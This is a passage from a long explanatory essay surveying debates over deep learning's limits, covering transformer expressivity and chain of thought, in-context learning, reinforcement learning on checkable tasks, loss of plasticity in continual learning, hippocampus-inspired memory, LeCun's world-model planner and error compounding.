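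If the pattern holds, the symbols and concepts built into Marcus's hybrid would help at first but later hinder it, and approaches without them would overtake it. Amodei thinks the essay makes the same point as his 2017 document.

The lesson is a much weaker objection to Chollet's view. Search uses computation as readily as learning does, and search is what succeeded in the chess example. A program-synthesis system that discovers its own library of operations is also a general method that improves with computation. Sutton's argument is about what designers should leave out. It does not show that predicting text is the right thing to scale, and Sutton himself now doubts that it is.

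### What good prediction requires

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that a good enough predictor of text has to model the people, events and reasoning that produced it. His example is a detective novel that ends with the words "the murderer is" and a name. To predict the name well, a model has to work out who did it from the clues.

The mathematics supports part of this. The average loss of a language model has two components:

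average loss = H + KL

H is the loss of a perfect predictor, which measures how unpredictable the text is. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only if they match everywhere. A perfect predictor would therefore have to give the right answer after "37 × 48 =" whenever the text does. There are about eight thousand trillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, so memorising their products is impractical, whereas a procedure for multiplication takes far less space.

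But real models are not perfect predictors, and even a nearly perfect one can lack a rare skill altogether. If a skill matters for one token in a million, and lacking it adds 5 to the loss on each of those tokens, the model's average loss rises by only 0.000005, which is negligible next to a loss of 1.97. Training on prediction rewards a model for learning what generates the data, but the reward can be tiny for the abilities that people find impressive.

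In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no information about the board or the rules. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal values, and when they changed those values, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The network had learned something close to the process that generated the data.

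Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave valid turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that do not exist, and the models did much worse when a detour forced them off the expected route. So low prediction loss can come from either an accurate model of the source of the data or a patchwork that works on typical inputs.

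### One pass and many

Chollet's argument against continuous mappings is strongest for a single pass through the network. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and in each layer all positions in the text can gather information from earlier positions simultaneously. A longer input adds parallel work but no successive stages, so a network with 40 layers performs 40 stages whether the question has ten words or ten thousand.

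Computer scientists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that circuits are a better comparison than ordinary programs because a transformer's layers, like those of a circuit, work as parallel stages. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single transformer pass cannot go beyond TC⁰, assuming that its numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. They attribute this limit to parallelism, which also makes transformers fast to train on a huge scale, and they expect any equally parallel architecture to have a similar limit.

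Shuffling cards shows what is missing. Put five cards in the order ABCDE and follow three instructions:

| Instruction | Order of the cards |
|---|---|
| Start | ABCDE |
| Swap the first and second cards | BACDE |
| Move the first card to the end | ACDEB |
| Swap the second and fifth cards | ABDEC |

Each line depends only on the line above it and the current instruction, so anyone who writes down the lines can continue forever. Getting the last line directly from a thousand instructions is much harder, because their order matters. By contrast, to track a coin that someone keeps turning over, one only has to know whether the number of turns is odd or even, and counting is easy to do in parallel.

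A language model that writes a chain of thought can produce the table line by line. Each token it writes adds another pass, so the number of successive stages grows with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length n:

- With no intermediate steps, the model stays within TC⁰.
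- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, the gain is slight.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. Tracking five cards is a task of this kind, with 120 states.
- If it grows as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

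The proof builds a transformer that imitates a Turing machine. Each token the transformer writes records one change to the machine's tape. To read a given place on the tape, the transformer looks back for the most recent change there. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The claim that chain of thought adds power for card tracking relies on a widely believed conjecture about circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use slightly idealised transformers.

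*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on a version of the card problem with 60 possible orders, where a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. Small transformers that wrote out every intermediate order were right every time, on sequences of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler before the model answered, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Writing down only every second order, or fewer, did not help. Without any written steps, a two-layer network kept track for about 8 instructions, a four-layer network for about 30 and an eight-layer network for about 110. Depth therefore determines how many instructions a network can follow in a single pass, although it hardly affected the loss in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

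These results answer the strongest form of the mapping argument. A fixed network in a loop can carry out any procedure that an ordinary computer can in polynomial time, given enough steps and room to write them. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal are clear that this does not mean training will find them.

He and colleagues found two examples of the gap. On a different shuffling problem, one that a single pass could in principle solve, networks trained without written steps were right only a quarter of the time on long inputs. Large models had trouble even with a chain of thought. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the 60-order problem in words, with a full table of what each instruction does. It was right 62% of the time after four instructions and 29% after eight. The loop lets a model work systematically,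 but the model has to be trained to use it reliably.

The addition errors that Chollet describes are another failure of training. He writes in *Deep Learning with Python* that language models add long numbers correctly only about 70% of the time unless they run code. Addition is well within TC⁰, so a single pass could do it without error.

### Learning from the prompt

Researchers understand one simple mechanism of in-context learning well. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The mechanism uses two attention heads, which are parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Quillfeather" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. The first head has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Quillfeather" is marked with "Mrs". The second head, called the induction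 head, finds the word marked with "Mrs" and makes it the likely next word.

This works even for a name that appears nowhere in the training data, because the copying rule is in the weights and the name comes from the prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using their context. In small models, removing the heads damaged that ability. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

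Another mechanism looks more like Chollet's database. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts containing pairs of opposites, such as "hot, cold". They averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over many such prompts into a single list of numbers, which they called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal values during an unrelated prompt with no examples made the model give opposites. The examples had apparently selected an operation that the model had already learned, which is how Chollet thinks in-context learning works in general. But Todd and colleagues also found that some vectors could be added together to make a model perform a combined task, which does not fit his claim that models cannot recombine what they have learned.

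The two accounts predict different answers on a task that was not in the training data. For example, a model trained only on lines through the origin with slopes of 2 and 5 might be given the points (1, 3) and (2, 6), which lie on a line with slope 3, and asked for the value at x = 4. It would answer 8 if it retrieves the closest stored line and 12 if it works out the slope from the prompt.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), training transformers on random linear functions of 20 variables, with a new function in every prompt. After 40 examples of an unseen function, the model's error was below 0.001, close to that of least squares, the standard statistical method. Training had included 32 million functions, but the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2, so looking up a stored function cannot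 explain the result.

Whether a model falls back on functions it saw in training or learns a new one from the prompt can depend on how varied its training was. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of linear functions. With few functions, the models answered as if every new prompt used one of the functions from training. Above a threshold in the tens of thousands, they handled unseen functions nearly as well as a standard regression method. This supports Amodei's view that broad training makes networks generalise.

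Chollet could fairly reply that these models had memorised one very useful program, regression. But he would then be giving up most of the original objection, because a stored program that can work out an unlimited number of new functions from examples is a learning algorithm. The experiments cover only simple mathematical functions, so they leave open how wide a range of tasks such a program can handle.

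Full-size language models are harder to test because nobody can list everything in their training data. Researchers can instead change the labels on the examples in a prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models examples with random labels and found that accuracy hardly fell, which suggests that the examples mainly showed the models which familiar task to do. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) consistently swapped the labels, so that positive film reviews were labeled "negative". Small models kept using the ordinary meanings, while large ones tended to follow the examples. Models therefore both recognize familiar tasks and learn from the examples, and larger models seem to rely more on what the prompt contains.

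Learning from a prompt also bears on the objection that networks need too much data. Amodei concedes that models train on trillions of tokens while people hear or read far fewer words, and he calls this a real puzzle. He suggests thinking of training as something between human evolution and human learning, because evolution gives a brain its initial structure, while a network starts with random weights. On this view, a person learning a job is fairly compared with a model reading its prompt. The analogy is only partly convincing, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far less than a model's training text.

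### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A model trained only to predict text learns to continue it as its writers would, mistakes included. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each one. The program compares the final answer with the known answer for a mathematics problem, or runs a set of tests for code. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely.

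In a common method called GRPO, the signal for each attempt is its reward minus the average reward of all attempts at the same problem. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so before rescaling, every token in the two correct solutions gets a signal of +0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

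Defenders argue that this goes beyond imitation because it rewards solutions that work, whether or not a person would have written them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, without using any human games. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of reasoning, raised a language model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps. Amodei says that performance on a wide range of tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points.

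Sceptics reply that the models may already have had the ability before this training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. By this measure, a model that is right 2% of the time has a 1 − 0.98^256, or 99%, chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both were given many attempts. The researchers concluded that training had made models more likely to use solutions they could already find, and had made some other solutions less likely.

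Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) further supported this view in *Spurious Rewards*. They rewarded a Qwen model at random, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something the model could already do. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

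However, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (*ProRL*, 2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. After this training, it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Allowing many attempts can also overstate the original model's ability, because it can sometimes correctly guess an answer that is a whole number below 1,000.

The distinction between adding an ability and sharpening one matters much less for long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The model could already do each step, but in practice it can now complete a task that it could not complete before. Human experts improve in a similar way. Language models have also solved open problems in mathematics, so reinforcement learning does not confine them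 to repeating published solutions.

This kind of training doesn't remove the limits of a single pass. He and colleagues trained their card-tracking networks with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The networks were right 71% to 80% of the time with their written steps and no better than chance without them.

Amodei's main doubt about scaling concerns tasks with no quick test of success, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He says that skills from checkable tasks already carry over to others, and compares this to the improvement from GPT-1, which learned from a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, to GPT-2, which learned from a wide range and did much better. Patel asked why, in that case, companies pay for custom training environments to teach models to use office software,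 when a person could pick it up on the job. Amodei answered that the purpose is breadth rather than covering every skill one by one. If he is right, each new environment should improve models on tasks that no environment covers, and developers should need fewer of them over time.

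## The case for designs that learn continually, remember and plan

A third group of researchers thinks the main weakness of current systems is that they cannot keep learning while in use. These researchers accept neural networks but object to training a model once, mostly on text that people wrote, and then freezing its weights. Richard Sutton wants agents that learn from their own actions for as long as they run. Others want to add a memory modelled on the brain's hippocampus. Yann LeCun, who developed the convolutional network in the late 1980s, wants a system that plans with an internal model of the physical world.

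### Learning from experience

In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a start-up in Toronto, to build agents that learn while they operate. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab ultimately wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as it acts, using only 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode about the company, Sutton estimated that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

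No existing scale could confirm such a fraction, but Sutton explained his reasoning to Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, while an agent needs to know what will happen if it acts. If a user's reply is unexpected, the model's weights do not change. Sutton also thinks language models have no real goal, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong. Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning seems to give them goals, such as solving a hard mathematics problem. Sutton replied that mathematics is mostly computation from given assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by observing it.

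In June 2026 Sutton went further and argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. This claim is too strong, at least for mathematics, where language models have solved open problems.

His alternative is an agent that receives a continuous stream of sensations and rewards, and learns to act in ways that increase the rewards. It has four parts:

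- The policy chooses what to do.
- The value function predicts how well things will turn out.
- Perception turns sensations into a summary of the current situation.
- The transition model predicts what each action would lead to.

The value function lets the agent learn from distant goals. Suppose a chess-playing agent estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then captures a knight and raises its estimate to 70%. In temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton helped invent, the 20-point rise reinforces the capture immediately, before the game ends. Sutton expects the same principle to work for a goal that takes ten years, such as building a company.

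Sutton and Javed think an agent must never stop learning, because the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that the agent's knowledge is always an approximation. They call this the big world hypothesis. For example, a new employee has to learn the preferences of particular clients, which nobody could have put into a training set. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a computation embedded in the world it is learning about.

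The hypothesis is a good reason for an agent to keep learning after its release, but it does not settle where the agent should store what it learns. Sutton wants new knowledge in the weights, but an assistant could also store some of it, such as a client's preferences, in a file. The case for weights is stronger for skills that are hard to put into words, such as a feel for how an unfamiliar machine responds.

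Patel's main objection was that a language model could be the starting point for an agent that learns from experience. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been, because researchers get locked into it. His argument rests on past cases, mostly games and other problems where experience is easy to get.

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton considers such learning a thin layer on top of the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Text is a sensible place to start training if much of what people can do depends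 on culture, but not if Sutton is right.

Sutton's plan for such an agent is OaK ("Options and Knowledge"). According to The Decoder, the agent would begin with no knowledge of any particular world, and every goal would take the form of a single reward number to maximise. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) adds that all its parts would learn continually, that it would keep creating its own abstractions, and that each weight would have its own step size (the 0.1 in the earlier example of gradient descent). A weight that holds settled knowledge could then change very slowly while others adapt quickly.

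### Why networks forget, and why they stop learning

A network that keeps training loses old skills as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It also gradually loses the ability to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

A network with two weights is enough to show forgetting:

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose both weights are 1, so the network correctly outputs 2 for the old task's input, (1, 1). The new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Training on the new task raises w₁ from 1 to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because w₂'s input is 0. The network now gets the new task right but outputs 4 on the old one.

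The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both tasks, so the network has enough capacity. Gradient descent finds those weights if the network trains on both examples together. When the network trains only on the new example, the loss does not include the old task, so nothing stops the shared weight from moving.

Loss of plasticity has other causes. If training pushes a ReLU unit's input below zero for every example, the unit always outputs zero and its gradient is zero, so gradient descent never changes its weights again. Other units become near-copies of each other, or their weights grow so large that they are hard to change. A new network's random weights give it a wide variety of units, but long training reduces that variety.

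Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, measured the effect in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They gave networks a long series of tasks using 1,000 classes of photographs from the ImageNet collection. In each task, the network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. It went through 1,200 small training images 250 times, and the researchers tested it on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, and they did not run out, because the classes form about half a million possible pairs.

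The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. Forgetting cannot explain the decline, because the researchers tested each network only on the task it had just learned.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 classes of image, with five new classes added at a time. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate by the end. In a third, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Even when its surroundings stayed the same, it improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt.

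### Resetting the least useful units

The researchers' remedy is continual backpropagation, which is ordinary training with occasional resets. The algorithm keeps a running score for how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15 at that step. Periodically, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. This also sets the unit's score to zero, so the algorithm protects it from another reset until it has had time to become useful. In the 100-class experiment, this protection lasted 1,000 updates, and the algorithm reset about one unit every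 200 updates in a layer of 512.

Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment and outperformed the other methods on the ImageNet tasks. With a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the robot improving throughout. Dohare and colleagues concluded that gradient descent needs a random component to keep learning. But on the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, was enough to keep a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The evidence for random resets is stronger in the other two experiments, where the penalty alone did not solve the problem.

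According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton also says that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but the 2024 experiments do not show this. In the 100-class experiment, the researchers kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the result. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) describes tests on other simulated robots, where continual backpropagation generally did no better than the method it was added to. The paper's explanation is that the networks could still learn but could not retain what they had learned.

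### What happens in language models

Dohare and colleagues could not afford to run such experiments on large language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) has since tested transformers with between 5 million and 314 million parameters. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, starting with English and then Chinese, with 5 billion tokens of each, and went through this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned.

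All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, but the decline began later in larger ones. Models with 5 and 12 million parameters got worse right after the first cycle, and one with 83 million only after the seventh. The largest model first improved by more than 1.5% on the researchers' measure, presumably because other languages helped it with Vietnamese. Doubling the parameters less than doubles the time before the decline begins. The decline also appeared when the languages were mixed throughout, so abrupt changes of language are not necessary to cause it.

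By the end of its seventh cycle, the 83-million-parameter model had trained on 280 billion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter, compared with 20 per parameter for Chinchilla. Loss of plasticity may therefore matter little for a single training run of a large model, but more for a model meant to learn for years.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks kept their ability to learn much longer when one task gradually turned into the next. They argue that real change is often gradual, as when the word "sick" came to mean "cool" as well as "ill". Their result suggests that the usual experiments, which switch tasks suddenly, exaggerate the loss of this ability.

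Forgetting is a more immediate difficulty, because it can appear after a single round of further training. How much a model forgets depends on the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning. Llama and Qwen models forgot less with reinforcement learning and did at least as well on the new task. The researchers attribute the difference in forgetting to the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, which are already likely under its current weights, so training has to change the model less.

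*RL's Razor* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, models forgot more the further their output probabilities moved from those of the original model, as measured by KL divergence. But reinforcement learning may also be slower. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters kept more of its internal circuits intact with reinforcement learning but learned the new task more slowly. These experiments cover one or a few new tasks, far fewer than an agent would meet in years of work.

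### Two memory systems in the brain

Brains also have to learn new things without destroying old knowledge. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that they do this with two systems. The hippocampus records an event after a single exposure, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and extracts general knowledge from many events. The hippocampus replays its records, partly during sleep, so the cortex receives new events mixed with old ones.

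The theory drew on experiments with neural networks. The researchers taught a network about penguins, which are birds but swim and cannot fly. Training on penguins alone damaged the network's knowledge of other animals. When the researchers mixed the penguin facts with the older ones, the network learned more slowly but with little damage. The two-weight network above behaves the same way.

Evidence from patients also points to separate memory systems. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept most of his older knowledge and could still learn new manual skills.

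AI researchers have used replay for years, for instance in DeepMind's Atari system. Stored examples may help a network keep its ability to learn, known as plasticity, as well as reduce forgetting. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports on a small transformer that received stored examples along with each new one. In a simple test of predicting numbers, the transformer improved over successive tasks, while an ordinary network without stored examples lost its ability to learn.

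Park (2026) goes further in *Position* and calls explicit memory, which depends on the hippocampus, the cornerstone of AGI. Explicit memory covers facts and events a person can consciously recall, while implicit memory covers skills and habits, such as riding a bicycle. Park thinks that language models have only implicit memory, and that long-term planning, knowing what one knows, and symbolic reasoning all need explicit memory.

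Park sets eight requirements for an artificial explicit memory, and an example shows how most of them fit together. Suppose a memory has 1,000 positions, and a holiday by the sea activates only positions 12, 407 and 833. A different holiday should activate mostly other positions, so the two records stay separate. After one exposure, the memory strengthens the connections among the three active positions and weakens those to inactive ones. Later, the word "summer" activates position 12, its connections activate the other two, and the memory returns the whole record. Prediction error does not drive the update, so the memory can store an event even if the model predicted it perfectly.

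### Do weights resemble implicit memory?

Park bases the comparison on how language models learn. Their weights change gradually over many repetitions, like habits, and errors drive the changes, much as dopamine signals do in the brain. Each piece of knowledge is spread over many weights, and a prompt triggers a response automatically.

These similarities are real, but they concern the learning process rather than its result. Psychologists usually identify explicit memory by the ability to state a fact, as a model does when it names the capital of France. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) describes a 25-million-parameter transformer that learned both a set of facts and a procedure for searching a network of connected points. The same training method produced both, so gradual, error-driven learning does not by itself limit a model to habits.

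Complementary learning systems theory is a closer comparison, with the weights acting as the slow-learning cortex. Park rejects this because general knowledge in people is flexible. Someone who learns that A is B also knows that B is A, but language models trained on the first statement often fail on the second. Park also reports that GPT-5 added up a string of 108 ones and got 120. It had also learned that a building in the game StarCraft costs 200 units of gas, but when a question gave the cost as 150, it invented a justification for that figure.

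Such failures show that knowledge in the weights can be unreliable, but people also accept false premises and lose count. Park's own evidence from patients fits the cortex comparison better. Some people with damage to the hippocampus lose their memory for events but keep their general knowledge and fluent language. A language model similarly keeps its knowledge and fluency between conversations but doesn't remember the conversations themselves.

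The comparison also leaves out the context window. A model can use a fact after reading it once in the prompt, and an induction head can recover a name from a partial cue. The whole system therefore has some of the abilities Park asks for, at least while the text is in the window. A model without external memory is a little like Molaison, who could hold a conversation but did not remember it afterwards.

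Park admits that the claim is hard to refute. A model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks explicit memory, but a later model may succeed only because its developers added similar problems to the training data. To avoid this difficulty, Park proposes that developers leave every multiplication problem out of the training data, then teach the model addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it can multiply. Success would be strong evidence against the view that networks learn only habits.

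The patients show what the human brain cannot do without a hippocampus. Their cases support the idea that a system needs some way to remember new events, but they do not prove that AGI needs a hippocampus, because a machine may reach the same ability in another way. Engineers have already added several kinds of memory to language models, with mixed success.

### LeCun's planner

LeCun described his design in the paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It has six modules:

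- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
- The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts how the state will change, including after an action.
- The cost module rates how undesirable each state is. One part is fixed, like pain or hunger, and another learns to predict future costs.
- The short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states with their costs. LeCun compares it to the hippocampus.
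- The actor proposes sequences of actions.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

Suppose a robot has to move a cup to a shelf. The actor proposes a straight path, and the world model predicts that the arm will knock over a glass, which has a high cost. The actor then tries other paths until it finds one with a low predicted cost. The robot makes the first movement, looks at the result and plans again. For familiar tasks, the actor can respond without searching, as people do when they drive a route they know well.

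The world model does not try to predict every detail. A car's camera sees thousands of moving leaves, and no system could predict them all or would need to. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, therefore predicts a summary of the future. One network, the encoder, turns the current images x into a list of numbers s(x). Another encoder does the same for the later images y, and a predictor tries to get from the first list to the second. With an action a, the loss is:

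loss = ‖predictor(s(x), a) − s(y)‖²

The encoders can leave out information about the leaves and keep information about the other cars. But they could also produce the same numbers for every image, which would make the loss zero without teaching the system anything. Training has to prevent this, for example by also requiring the numbers to vary from image to image.

There is some evidence that the approach works for simple physical tasks. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers at Meta, including LeCun, trained such a network on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms that used the network to plan could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere in two laboratories that were not in the training data.

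LeCun then left Meta to found AMI, which builds world models. Its first funding was a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In July 2026 LeCun said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. Vision supplies an enormous amount of data, but the data contains less information than its size suggests because one moment looks much like the next. General intelligence also doesn't require vision, since children born blind develop it.

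### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is that errors build up in long answers. Because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input, one mistake can lead to others. If every step has a probability p of being acceptable, and one bad step ruins the answer, the chance of getting through n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that chance is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument.

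The arithmetic is right, but it only applies if errors are independent. Suppose a model makes 100 errors across 100 tasks of 100 steps each, an error rate of 1% per step. If the errors fall at random, about 37 tasks will have none, but if they all fall in ten difficult tasks, the other 90 will have none.

The argument also assumes that a model can never recover from an error. Suppose that at each step, a model on the right track has a 1% chance of leaving it, and a model that has gone wrong has a 20% chance of returning. The chance that the model is on the right track settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, and is the same after 1,000 steps as after 100. Models trained to reason recheck their work, and they write correct proofs thousands of tokens long, which would almost never happen if each token had a 1% chance of introducing an error that couldn't be corrected.

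Errors still compound on some tasks. On He and colleagues' card-shuffling problem, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 62% after four instructions to 29% after eight, below the 38% (0.62²) expected if errors were independent. An agent also can't undo some mistakes, such as sending the wrong email. The argument is therefore a good reason for caution on tasks where errors are hard to notice or undo, but it does not prove that language models must fail at long tasks.

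World models have the same weakness. To plan 100 steps ahead, a world model must make 100 predictions, each based on the one before. LeCun's robot limits the resulting errors by looking at the result of each action and planning again. A language model that runs its code and reads the error messages does much the same. Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge that a world model can be wrong, but see its main advantage as the ability to detect and correct errors.

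They tested the idea with FLUX, a game with rules in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning agents won about 79% of their games and language models about 11%. But the researchers had first turned the rules into a simulator, where the reinforcement learning agents trained with direct access to the state of the game. The language models had only text. The result shows that practice at the game and an accurate record of its state help a great deal, but it doesn't show that a network has to learn its world model in LeCun's way.

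### How different these designs are

Most of these proposals keep deep learning's central method, gradient descent. Continual backpropagation adds a few resets to it, and Dohare and colleagues write that loss of plasticity "is not intrinsic to deep learning". LeCun's modules also learn by gradient descent, and his planner can use gradients to improve a sequence of actions. His world model is itself a mapping from a state and an action to the next state. The differences are in the data, the target of the prediction and how the system uses the result.

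Park's memory is a larger departure because prediction error would not drive its updates. Park instead suggests Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. But the memory would store representations that an ordinary network produced, and Park wants to attach it to language models, not replace them.

Some researchers who helped build the current models now also want a new architecture. Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead the initial training of Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports on a video interview with them. In 2024 Tworek thought that large-scale reinforcement learning might produce AGI by 2025. He changed his mind because better test scores did not fully carry over to reliable work outside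 the laboratory. Whenever a model failed at something new, people still had to collect examples and retrain it.

Tworek thinks current models have no adequate way to learn after release. What they learn in context is lost when the context window fills up, and fine-tuning takes a lot of data and causes forgetting. He wants an architecture that learns how to learn, so that it can update itself from a few examples without losing old skills.

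Anil objects instead to the transformer's fixed number of layers. He regards chain of thought as a patch for this limit, and a slow and expensive one because it generates more tokens. The theorems on chain of thought do not contradict him, since they show what a model can compute with enough steps, not how efficiently it can do so. Neither founder insists on abandoning the transformer, and Anil says that a new architecture has no practical value unless it runs efficiently on real hardware.

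## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

Critics and defenders of deep learning agree that networks do well on inputs that resemble their training examples. They disagree about the rest. An input can be unfamiliar in at least four ways:

- Changed surface: the problem is the same, but the names, numbers or wording differ, or someone has added an irrelevant detail.
- Greater length: a known procedure has to run for more steps than in training, as when a network that learned to add five-digit numbers gets ten-digit ones.
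- New combinations: each part is familiar, but the parts have never appeared together.
- New rules: the task depends on something absent from the training data, such as the rules of a game that someone invented yesterday.

A network may still solve a problem when its names change but fail when the problem gets longer, so an experiment's result depends on which difference it tests.

### Is every new input an extrapolation?

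In the parabola example, interpolation meant giving answers for inputs between the smallest and largest training examples. With more dimensions, mathematicians often define interpolation using the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull.

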